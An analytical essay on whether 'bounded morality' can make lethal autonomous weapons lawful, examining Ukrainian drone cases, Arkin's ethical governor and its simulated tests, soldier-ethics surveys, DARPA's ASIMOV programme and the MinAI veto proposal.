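# Bounded Morality in Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Whether Limited Rules Can Be Enough, and What Happens When the Weapon Is Captured

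## What bounded morality means and what the law of war asks of a weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Bounded morality is one proposal for how such a weapon could behave acceptably. Engineers have no agreed way to build in the general moral sense that soldiers bring to whatever they meet. Proponents of bounded morality argue that a weapon with one job, in one kind of place, does not need that general sense, because it has to meet moral standards only in the situations it was designed for.

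That may well be right for some weapons. Whether it is right for a particular weapon depends on how much the weapon does by itself, what the law requires of the people who launch it, and what exactly they have bounded.

### Which weapons are autonomous

The war in Ukraine has examples of each neighbouring type. A person steers a remotely piloted drone all the way. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, both armies fly small drones whose pilots wear virtual reality headsets, watch live video from the drone and crash it into the target. Some of these drones trail an optical fibre, often for 20 kilometres or more according to DroneLife (2025), so that the pilot keeps control where jamming would cut a radio link.

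A human-approved weapon takes over only after a person has picked the target. DroneXL (2026) describes a drone with a guidance module from the company The Fourth Law. The operator finds and marks a target up to 1,000 metres away, which can be a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, and commits the strike. The drone then locks on and finishes the attack by itself, even if it loses all contact with the operator.

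The autonomous example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that, according to Ukrainian officers and investigators, people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and near the station it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. The evidence for this is fairly concrete. According to Meduza's (2026) summary, the drones had cameras but no antennas, none of the half-dozen flying together was transmitting, and each carried a small commercial computer. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could examine the stored terrain images and the kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise.

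The account calls for some caution because it comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia, which made the computers, confirmed the model, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kramer writes that the drone hit a wall on its way to the station, so bad navigation may have contributed more to the deaths than target selection did.

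The definition at the top of this section follows American policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes the US Defense Department's directive, which covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". In March 2026 the Service reported that international forums still had no agreed definition. In September a United Nations expert group adopted a working description by consensus, as its chair reported to the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference* on conventional weapons. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft wording "workable and principled". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks have yielded no mandate to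 negotiate a treaty and will run until 2028.

In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explains that the text classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon can still fit the description if humans fixed the class of targets in advance. Humans have determined the targets when the commander picks out a particular enemy formation, but the machine has selected them when the commander specifies only "tanks" and the machine finds some.

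In the gas station case, the better reading is that the drone selected the target, though one could argue that people chose the station and the drone only worked out where to hit it. The drone carried a target category, propane tanks, and people left it to find a tank at the end of the flight.

The boundary of autonomy is also unclear when a human watches the weapon and can intervene. In the common terms used by the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), a human "in the loop" must act before the weapon fires, a human "on the loop" can step in, and an "out of the loop" weapon selects and engages targets alone. The entry treats the last two as differing in degree. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector has an off switch, and so in principle a supervisor, but it is still autonomous because it selects and shoots targets itself, usually faster than the supervisor could react.

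### Where the phrase comes from

The term "bounded morality" appears in the title of a 2004 workshop paper by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, *Artificial Morality: Bounded Rationality, Bounded Morality and Emotions*. The title plays on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that real decision-makers have limited time, information and computing power. Later work cites Wallach's paper for the idea that a machine working in a constrained domain faces only limited moral demands, and so may not need the full human range of empathy, emotion and social understanding.

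Two years later Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, gave the phrase its first clear statement. Their article is not about weapons, and its examples are driverless trains, search engines, and a credit card company's computer that blocked Colin Allen's card at a petrol station. They suggest that an engineer, as opposed to a philosopher or a psychologist, would probably build a moral machine by treating ethics as one more set of constraints on the program. These could be specific ("Obey posted speed limits") or abstract ("Never cause harm to a human being"). They could be hard, so that the machine never breaks them, or soft, so that other goals can sometimes stretch them. The engineer would then have to find the right constraints and a formula for cases where they conflict. The resulting machine would have a "bounded morality", behaving inoffensively as long as every situation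 it encounters fits within the constraints its designers predicted.

"Inoffensively" is a deliberately low bar, since the machine need not do any good or understand why an act is wrong. But the definition applies only "so long as" the machine is in a situation its designers predicted, and it does not cover the situations they missed. Earlier in the same article, Allen and colleagues warn that engineers commonly find they cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, partly because separate teams build the parts and perhaps nobody grasps how the whole will respond. This does not refute bounded morality, which was always conditional, but it is a reason to focus on whether the condition holds.

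The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology extended the phrase to warfare. In a magazine debate, Arkin (2015) opposed an outright ban on lethal autonomous weapons and proposed limiting them to specialised missions where bounded morality applies. A footnote to his citation of the 2006 article defines bounded morality as adherence to moral standards "within the situations that a system has been designed for". His examples of such missions are room clearing (going through a building room by room to deal with any enemy inside), countersniper operations (finding a hidden shooter and firing back), and guarding the perimeter of the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea.

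Arkin would also use the weapons only in high-intensity wars between states and never in counterinsurgency, where they would encounter more civilians. They would work alongside soldiers, and a human could override them while they were running. Arkin supported a moratorium until research had shown a humanitarian benefit.

Arkin also judges success by comparison, expecting a machine to be more ethical in battle than human soldiers, not perfectly ethical. Soldiers commit atrocities often enough that this is a low bar. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at, and it has no anger to cloud its judgement. It could also avoid scenario fulfilment, the psychologists' term for fitting what one sees to what one already expects. Arkin counts this among the causes of the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His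 design centres on an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against coded rules.

The 2006 definition limits bounded morality to situations that designers have predicted, while Arkin's 2015 argument limits it to particular missions, and one mission can contain many situations. Those at the perimeter of the demilitarised zone could plausibly fit on a short list, because few civilians have any business there. Room clearing is a much worse candidate, because naming the mission does not narrow the range of situations within it. Behind the next door there may be a gunman, a family, a wounded man reaching for something, or a gunman standing among the family.

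(A 2026 paper by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, uses the same phrase for a different idea, the limits that finite computing power places on anyone's moral reasoning.)

### The legal rules

The moral standards for a weapon are mostly those of the law of war, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law. Five terms come up often.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. A gunner may fire on an enemy ammunition truck but not on the school bus behind it.

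Proportionality bans an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. A commander may shell a mortar team in an empty orchard but may not bring down an apartment block full of civilians to kill one lookout on the roof.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians. A pilot who can destroy a bridge equally well at noon or at three in the morning should attack at three, when the road is empty.

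Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat, French for "out of the fight", which means they have surrendered, are helpless from wounds or sickness, or are in enemy hands. A rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands stops being a lawful target at that moment, but becomes one again if he picks the rifle back up.

Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when it may or must fire, and they are usually stricter than the law. For example, soldiers at a checkpoint may have orders to hold fire until a suspicious car has passed two warning signs, even if the law would let them shoot sooner.

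For some targets, distinction is the easiest of these to hand to a machine, but the duty to check a target has several parts. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, separates them in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker has to gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide what the object is in law, and then confirm that this particular object is the one about to be hit, a step Sari calls individuation. Sari notes that mobile rocket launchers are military objects under settled law, but the attacker still has to establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

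With a remotely piloted or human-approved weapon, people can do all four parts before they commit to the strike. With an autonomous weapon, they can only classify the type of target, build the profile that the sensors will match against, and set how close a match must be. Individuation and proportionality have to wait until the weapon is in the air and has found something. Nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing where the target is and who is near it.

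The ICRC, by contrast, interprets the law as requiring humans to make these legal judgements themselves. The people who activate a weapon must therefore be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it operates. Sari counters that at activation there is not yet any particular object to judge. This objection is strong for a weapon roaming over a town, but much weaker for one over a patch of open sea containing only enemy warships, where a person could reasonably judge every possible strike in advance.

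Sari sees three options for judgements that cannot be made in advance, each with a drawback. The weapon can hand control back to a human, but this gives up the speed that was the point of using it. Its software can make the judgement, but for proportionality this is widely agreed to be beyond current systems. Or the weapon can break off whenever an attack would require a judgement it cannot make. This would happen often, because even expected damage to an empty civilian building requires a proportionality judgement.

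All of these duties bind people, not machines. *Warfare* nevertheless requires the machine itself to understand context and tell combatants from civilians before anyone may lawfully use it. Sari applies the requirement to the system, operator and decision process as a whole. Bounded morality depends on something like Sari's version being true, because a machine with only a few rules cannot understand context itself. Those rules might be enough if people can supply the context by choosing where to send the machine.

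### Three things that can be bounded

"Bounded" can describe the weapon's rules, the kinds of case it meets, or the conditions under which people deploy it. The rules are what its software permits, forbids or requires. The cases are the situations its sensors actually encounter. The conditions are the area, the hours, the type of war and the orders. These meanings are easy to confuse because a good design matches the rules, cases and conditions to one another.

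The Harpy, a weapon that attacks only active air-defence radars, shows how they can differ. Made by Israel Aerospace Industries, it is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into. According to Sari, a crew can launch the Harpy into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives when it has a confirmed match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy aborts the attack.

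The weapon therefore has only two rules, to attack a match and to leave everything else alone. Neither rule concerns civilians, proportionality or surrender. The cases are whatever radars are switched on below. The designers had in mind a hostile radar on a truck in a field, but the weapon could detect an identical signal from the same truck in a hospital courtyard, or from a radar left running while its crew walks away under a white flag. The conditions are the area a commander marks on the map and how long the weapon may circle inside it.

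The case, the box and the library can each change while the other two stay the same. If the enemy drives the radar from the field into the hospital courtyard, only the case has changed, but proportionality, which hardly mattered in the field, becomes the central question. If the commander instead moves the box to a coast where a neutral navy uses the same model of radar, the weapon will attack a neutral ship, even though its software is unchanged. If a technician instead adds a signature to the library that resembles a civilian airport's radar, the airport becomes a target even though nothing on the ground has moved.

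Different people control each of these. Designers write the rules and commanders set the conditions, but nobody on the attacking side fully controls the cases, because the enemy and local civilians also affect which cases arise. The best argument for bounded morality is that well-chosen conditions can limit the cases to a few that simple rules handle correctly. Over an empty stretch of front, "attack a match" is almost the only rule a Harpy needs. The 2006 definition concerns the fit between rules and cases. Arkin's missions are mainly conditions, and they help only to the extent that they keep out cases the rules would handle badly.

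A weapon can stay within narrow bounds and still do what the law forbids, if people set those bounds around the wrong target. By the investigators' account, the drone in Zaporizhzhia was narrow in this sense, because it flew to one address and looked for a few types of object. But local air defence officials told Kramer that the Russian tests targeted civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres.

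An earlier Ukrainian test had almost no bounds. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a drone maker's account that ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years before, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The only limit was the area people had sent them to, so the lawfulness of the attack depended entirely on who happened to be there.

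## The case for putting the rules inside the weapon

Arkin's ethical governor would give a machine the built-in restraint that the quadcopters near Bakhmut lacked. His case for it rests on the claims that soldiers break the law often enough for an imperfect machine to improve on them, and that programmers can write the law in a form a machine can apply in combat. He has much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

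### Why a machine might behave better than a soldier

Suppose a soldier goes into a dark room and a man in the corner raises something that could be a pistol or a phone. If the soldier waits to find out and it is a pistol, he may die, so he has a good reason to shoot while he is still unsure. A robot in the same doorway could wait until the man either fires or starts talking on the phone, because if he fired, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier.

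Arkin's argument is strongest when it relies on the robot being expendable, because the robot then does not have to be cleverer than the soldier. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a commander can sacrifice a robot without reservation. He calls the resulting tactic "first-do-no-harm" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He adds that soldiers are also trained to accept risk for the sake of civilians, but some find this hard in practice.

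But Arkin wants robots to fight alongside soldiers, and if four soldiers are standing behind the robot in that doorway, waiting puts them at risk too. Their commander will probably want the robot to shoot about as early as a soldier would. The advantage is largest when it goes in well ahead of everybody else.

Arkin's other reasons mostly concern the soldier's state of mind. He collects the usual explanations for war crimes from military lawyers and historians. Soldiers want revenge for dead friends, or their commanders change too often to keep discipline. Troops use derogatory names for the enemy until they stop seeing them as people. Orders are vague, headquarters wants a high body count, and some men enjoy the power of killing. Revenge and pleasure in killing would not motivate a robot.

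But a demand for a high body count comes from superiors, and a robot would obey it more readily than a reluctant conscript. The same problem affects Arkin's longer list of reasons why people kill civilians in war, which he takes from Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics. The list includes ethnic cleansing, punishing a population to make it comply, and killing because it helps to win. Arkin is right that these ways of thinking are "alien" to artificial intelligence, but a government can think this way and choose the machine's targets accordingly. Someone chose the gas station in Zaporizhzhia as a target, and the drone didn't have to hate anyone to be used against it.

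Taking emotion out may also remove some restraint. To show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, Arkin cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned that figure, but if it is even roughly right, it suggests that many soldiers are unwilling to kill, and a robot would not share that reluctance.

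He also expects machines to detect more than soldiers do, using through-wall radar and acoustic and seismic sensors, and to combine reports from many sources before they fire. The drones in Zaporizhzhia fell far short of this. A robot in a squad could also record what the soldiers around it do and report abuses, and its presence alone might deter some abuses.

Arkin argues that if a robot would break the law of war less often than soldiers in the same position, then sending the soldiers leads to more civilian deaths, and there may be a moral duty to send the robot instead. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's 2003 position that armies ought to use precision-guided munitions in cities. He finds it contradictory that the group wants to ban autonomous weapons before research has settled whether they would protect civilians better.

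The comparison is logically sound, but the evidence is very different in the two cases. Precision-guided bombs existed in 2003, and investigators could inspect what they had hit. Nobody had built the law-abiding robot, so Arkin was comparing the known failings of soldiers with the hoped-for performance of a machine.

### The survey of soldiers in Iraq

Arkin relies heavily on one American survey for evidence of soldiers' failings, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The commanding general in Iraq requested the survey, and the team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, as Harben reported for the Army in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007),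 and also ran focus groups. Three earlier teams had studied mental health in Iraq, but this was the first to ask about ethics.

About 10% of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Arkin takes most of the following figures from the survey report, and those on torture come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

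| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a unit member for needless damage to property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

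Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents, and just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the mission done.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) break the soldiers' answers down further in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*. They report that 37% had insulted or cursed civilians to their faces, 13% had needlessly damaged property, and 6% had hit or kicked someone. Some of their figures differ from Arkin's. They report that 44% of soldiers were willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, while Arkin's number implies 55%. For needless damage to property, their figure is 31% and Arkin's is 43%. The reason for the differences is not obvious, but on either count roughly half of the soldiers would not commit to reporting a killing.

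The survey is good evidence that ordinary troops under stress fall well short of their own army's standards, but it is weaker evidence for armed robots. The most serious behaviours Warner and colleagues list are hitting and kicking, so the survey gives no rate for unlawful killing, which is what an armed robot would have to reduce. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam veterans that comes closer. All the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had either seen atrocities or taken some part in murdering civilians. These figures combine witnesses with participants, so they don't show how many men killed unlawfully.

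The causes of misconduct also matter to the argument. Troops with high anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. The Department of Defense replied that no one had shown that mental health problems cause such violations, and suggested that guilt over what people had done might be causing the depression. A later analysis by Warner and colleagues partly supports this. The amount and intensity of combat a soldier had seen best predicted unethical behaviour, and post-traumatic stress disorder predicted nothing further once they accounted for combat. This probably helps Arkin, because an army could screen out a few sick individuals if they were the cause, but it cannot keep its soldiers out of combat.

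Another result in the same paper, however, counts against Arkin's claim that it is unrealistic to expect normal people, even trained ones, to follow the law of war on a battlefield. Between December 2007 and January 2008, one American division in Iraq gave its troops an ethics session of 60 to 90 minutes. Officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, and the soldiers discussed in small groups what they would have done. Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys from before and after the training in one brigade of about 3,500. The share who said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property fell from 13.6% of 397 soldiers before the training to 5.0% of 421 about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

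This is limited evidence, because there was no untrained group for comparison, the second survey came later in the deployment, and soldiers who have just sat through an ethics class know which answers their officers want. Still, showing soldiers an hour and a half of film clips costs far less than developing a new class of robot. Arkin's robot should therefore be compared with a well-trained soldier, who sets a higher standard than the soldiers in the 2006 survey.

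### The conditions Arkin attaches

Arkin does not want anyone to field such robots yet. In 2013 he backed the moratorium that Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert on unlawful executions, had just called for, and he described the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as nearly a moratorium already. He would also accept a permanent ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties, but he was confident that they could. In 2015 he said that if his fellow researchers declared that a machine could never do better than soldiers even in narrow missions, he would take them to be saying that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable.

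His limits on missions and types of war would still apply after the moratorium. He also holds that a human must always be responsible for what the robot does, because the robot is not a moral agent.

The survey is awkward evidence for Arkin's condition that robots fight only in wars between states, because the Americans in Iraq in 2006 were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. The Department of Defense said this mixing of fighters and civilians was one of the things that made ethical conduct there difficult. In a tank battle on an empty plain, there are few civilians to mistreat, so a robot has little room to improve on human conduct.

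Arkin partly answers this by quoting the historian Joanna Bourke's judgement that atrocities were a feature of combat in both world wars, and armies fighting each other do end up in cities. But in a city, a robot would be among the crowds of civilians that the condition was supposed to exclude. The humanitarian benefit and the difficulty of the task both grow with the number of civilians nearby. Arkin's case therefore depends on missions with enough civilians for good behaviour to matter but few enough for coded rules to be adequate, and it is not clear how many such missions exist.

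### How the governor works

The governor is Arkin's attempt to show that the engineering is possible. His laboratory at Georgia Tech built a prototype in 2009, with US Army funding, and ran it in simulation. The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action based on the situation. The governor sits between that software and the parts that steer and shoot, and it checks any lethal action. The design requires that no response *ρ* that reaches the weapon belong to *P*, the set of all lethal responses that would be unethical in the present situation. If the control software proposes a response in *P*, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means doing nothing, and reports the rule responsible to the operator and the planning software. Because the governor is an add-on, engineers could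 attach it to many kinds of robot, but a captor might also be able to remove it.

Everything starts with what the sensors report. For each object they supply a pair (*p*, *λ*), where *p* is a category such as "combatant" and *λ* is how certain the system is about it. People set a threshold *τ* for each category before the mission. If *λ* falls below *τ*, the robot may not fire, although it can move closer or look from another angle to raise its certainty. Say a commander sets *τ* at 0.95 for combatants, and the sensors report a man with a rifle as (combatant, 0.90). The robot holds its fire. If it flies round to the other side and the figure rises to 0.97, the man becomes eligible for attack. (These numbers are only an illustration, since the design leaves the values to each mission.)

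Arkin uses the threshold to turn "hold fire when unsure" into a rule a computer can follow. The rule works only if *λ* is accurate. A system that mistakes a shepherd for a combatant with a certainty of 0.99 will easily pass the test. Whether real sensors do better is a separate question from whether the governor's logic is right.

The governor then turns the sensor reports, the map and the mission orders into short statements such as "Target Within Killzone" or "Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark". It posts these on an evidence board, a shared store that the rule-checking software reads, and recomputes them each time the control software proposes an action.

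The rules consist of prohibition constraints, which define when an attack is forbidden and come from the law of war or the rules of engagement, and obligation constraints, which define when an attack is required and come only from the rules of engagement. Each rule has a plain-language description for humans and a logical form for the machine. For example, the rule protecting cultural property has the form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", and it forbids the attack if both conditions are true. The weapon stores the law of war in long-term memory, which can be changed only with permission from two people, and the orders for a particular mission in short-term memory. Each rule also has a switch that lets an operator override it by making it active or inactive.

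The check itself runs only while someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and while there is a military need. It goes in this order:

1. If the system has not identified the target with enough certainty, it holds fire.
2. It checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it also tells friendly forces to come and take a prisoner.
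3. It checks the obligations. If none applies, it holds fire and carries on with the mission.
4. It looks for a weapon and a release point that keep the damage within the permitted level. If there is no such combination, it blocks the attack.
5. It fires.

The robot attacks only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition applies. It therefore does not fire unless somebody has written a rule requiring it to, which is a sensible default for a lethal machine.

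However, the default protects civilians from only some of the programmers' omissions. A forgotten obligation lets a lawful target escape and leaves no civilian worse off, but if the programmers forget a prohibition, the attack can go ahead, because a broad obligation such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" will cover it. Allen and colleagues' condition for bounded morality was that designers have predicted every situation the machine will meet. In the governor, that mostly means predicting every situation that needs a prohibition.

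In the fourth and most intricate step, the prototype starts with the most effective weapon for the target. It evaluates every release point that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" (damage to buildings plus casualties) from each of the rest. It keeps the release point with the lowest figure. If that figure is still too high, it repeats the process with a less effective weapon.

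Someone rates the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and a table sets how much collateral damage each rating permits.

| Military necessity | No damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
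| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's group needed values to run the simulation and used hypothetical ones, but the bottom row is still odd. At level 5, the table permits every category of damage, so only a prohibition can stop the attack. Under the legal rule on proportionality, some amount of civilian harm is excessive no matter how valuable the target is.

### Two simulated attacks

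Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone flying a set route over two "kill zones" where it had permission to attack. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The group set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that any restraint could come only from the governor. They rated military necessity at 2 because the area had no high-priority targets.

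In one test, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers are inside a kill zone, the drone has identified them with enough certainty, and the control software orders an attack. The programmers had classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks, so the evidence board records that the target is near one. The rule on cultural property then applies, and the governor blocks the attack and reports why.

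This is a good result, but the evidence board has no entry for the funeral. The governor blocked the attack because of the location, and would also have blocked an attack on soldiers setting up a mortar among the graves. If the mourners had gathered in an open field, the rule about location would not have applied, and if an obligation to attack groups of soldiers had been in force, the governor would have gone on to choose a weapon.

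In the other test the drone finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone. A hospital stands close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor moves on to the search. It uses these invented figures for the effect of each weapon on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

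| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The governor starts with the bomb. A prohibition rules out release points that would damage the hospital, and level 2 rules out those that would damage the apartment building, because it doesn't permit that much harm. Eventually the governor finds a point that spares both buildings. The people in the taxi may still die, but the prototype counts this as low collateral damage, which level 2 allows, so the attack goes ahead.

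The search looks for the least harmful place to drop the most effective weapon, not the least harmful way to destroy the convoy, and it stops as soon as it finds an acceptable place. The drone also had four Hellfires. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, firing all four would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, chance of destroying the convoy, and each missile would endanger civilians only within 20 feet. A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90% chance. But the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon, and the governor never compared the two options because the bomb had already passed.

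The bomb damages buildings up to 500 feet away but can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, so a hospital can be too far away to be damaged while its patients are still at risk. Yet the demonstration identifies only the civilians in the taxi as potential deaths. Perhaps walls are supposed to protect the others, but they might not protect a patient near a window.

The outcome also depends heavily on the rating of 2. At level 1 the table permits no collateral damage, so the taxi would have ruled out that bomb drop, and the governor would have had to find a release point that caused none or try the missiles. At level 5 the apartment building would lose its guaranteed protection, which came only from the damage limit, although the search would still favour a release point that spared it. The hospital has its own prohibition, which protects it at every level.

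The governor handles one part of proportionality, working out where a bomb does less damage. People do the harder part, deciding how many civilian deaths a convoy is worth, when they fill in the table and choose the rating. That division is defensible if one judges the people and the machine as one system, as Sari does. The drawback is that the person who entered the 2 did not know about the taxi.

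The demonstration showed that a program can hold some of the law of war as explicit rules, stop a controller that fires too readily from breaking them, and report which rule applied. It assumed that the drone's identification of enemy soldiers, its map locations for the hospital and the cemetery, and its blast estimates were all correct. Arkin's group acknowledged the largest of these assumptions, calling accurate target identification a major assumption of the research. The group published no comparison with human pilots facing the same cemetery and taxi scenarios, so the demonstration does not show whether the governor would have done better than they would.

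### Work since the prototype

Arkin later described the work modestly. In 2010 he called it very preliminary and listed target recognition and translating treaties into rules a machine could use among the remaining "daunting problems". In 2013 he wrote that the laboratory had taken "baby-steps" and had nothing an army could field, and that other researchers might well find a better approach.

Publications listed by the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab describe additions to the design, including an "ethical adaptor", which changes a robot's behaviour using an artificial version of a moral emotion such as guilt, and an advisor that deals with a human's responsibility before a mission begins. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner extended the research beyond weapons to robots that care for children and the elderly.

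It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever meant to use the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in a finished project, though the Pentagon did keep talking to Arkin.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) observe that earlier defenders of such weapons argued from consequences, as Arkin does when he counts the lives a robot might save. They instead defend the weapons using just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. They are trying to answer critics who think some killings are wrong however many lives are saved, and who therefore have no reason to accept Arkin's argument. Robert Sparrow, who opposes the weapons, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted domains is stronger than critics have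 acknowledged. He still thinks it is wrong to let them, for reasons that have little to do with how often they make mistakes.

The programme that most directly follows up Arkin's question is run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals in January 2024 for 24 months of work on measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. ASIMOV does not build weapons or the software to control them. By December 2024, DARPA (2024) had signed seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. CoVar, one of the smaller companies, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024).

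The contractors generate simulated battle scenes, run existing targeting software through them, and score the software against the Pentagon's five principles for artificial intelligence, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The scoring is modeled on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close an invention is to working use.

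A government team then tests the scoring method. "Coverage" is the share of scenarios and software that the method can score. "Repeatability" is how much the score moves when a scenario changes slightly. In the programme's later phase, "compactness" is how few separate measurements the method needs to keep 90% of its earlier coverage.

Repeatability is a reasonable concern. The governor's attack on the convoy depended on cut-offs for certainty and damage, and with any cut-off, a small change in the scene can turn "hold fire" into "attack". A score for ethical difficulty would also be useful. Arkin lists both guarding a demilitarised zone and clearing rooms as suitable missions, and a working benchmark might show how much they differ in difficulty.

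T. J. Klausutis, the DARPA programme's manager, called the project "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

Even if ASIMOV succeeded, it would not test the governor's largest assumption, which is that the weapon identifies objects correctly. According to the call for proposals, the programme aims to understand how weapons reason about ethically complex attacks, not how well their algorithms detect and recognise objects. A weapon could score well by never attacking anything it has labelled a hospital, and still bomb a hospital it has labelled a barracks. Testing Arkin's comparative claim would also require putting trained soldiers through the same scenarios and scoring them in the same way.

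## The case for a weapon that only refuses plainly forbidden attacks

Arkin's governor has to judge a whole attack, including whether the people in the cemetery are soldiers and how much damage destroying a convoy would justify. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, would have the weapon do much less. People would choose the target as they do now, and the weapon could only call off the attack. It would do so if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site such as a hospital or school, or a signal of surrender.

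Jai Galliott, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, and Jason Scholz, then chief scientist of an Australian defence research centre, call this minimally-just AI, or MinAI. They argued against a ban on AI in weapons, using examples of accidents with ordinary weapons, such as a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. A missile with MinAI is a guided missile that can refuse an attack. It is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used so far, because somebody else has selected its target.

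### How the veto differs from the governor

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, which reasons about everything an attacker may or must do. They consider Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at MaxAI.

| Step | Governor (MaxAI) | MinAI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the attack | The robot's control software does it | People do it, and supply the target data from outside |
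| Identifying the target | Holds fire unless its certainty reaches a threshold | Does not check that the target is military |
| Rules that forbid an attack | Whatever programmers have coded from the law of war and the rules of engagement | A short, fixed list of protected symbols, sites and signs of surrender |
| Rules that require an attack | Coded obligations | None |
| Harm to bystanders | Searches for a weapon and release point within a damage limit | Leaves this to people before launch |
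| If no rule applies | Holds fire | Lets the attack go on |

The last row shows that the two designs have opposite defaults. If cloud covers the target, the governor's certainty drops and it holds fire, whereas a MinAI missile detects no red cross and flies on. The missile's safety therefore depends on the people who chose the target and on which of their errors it catches.

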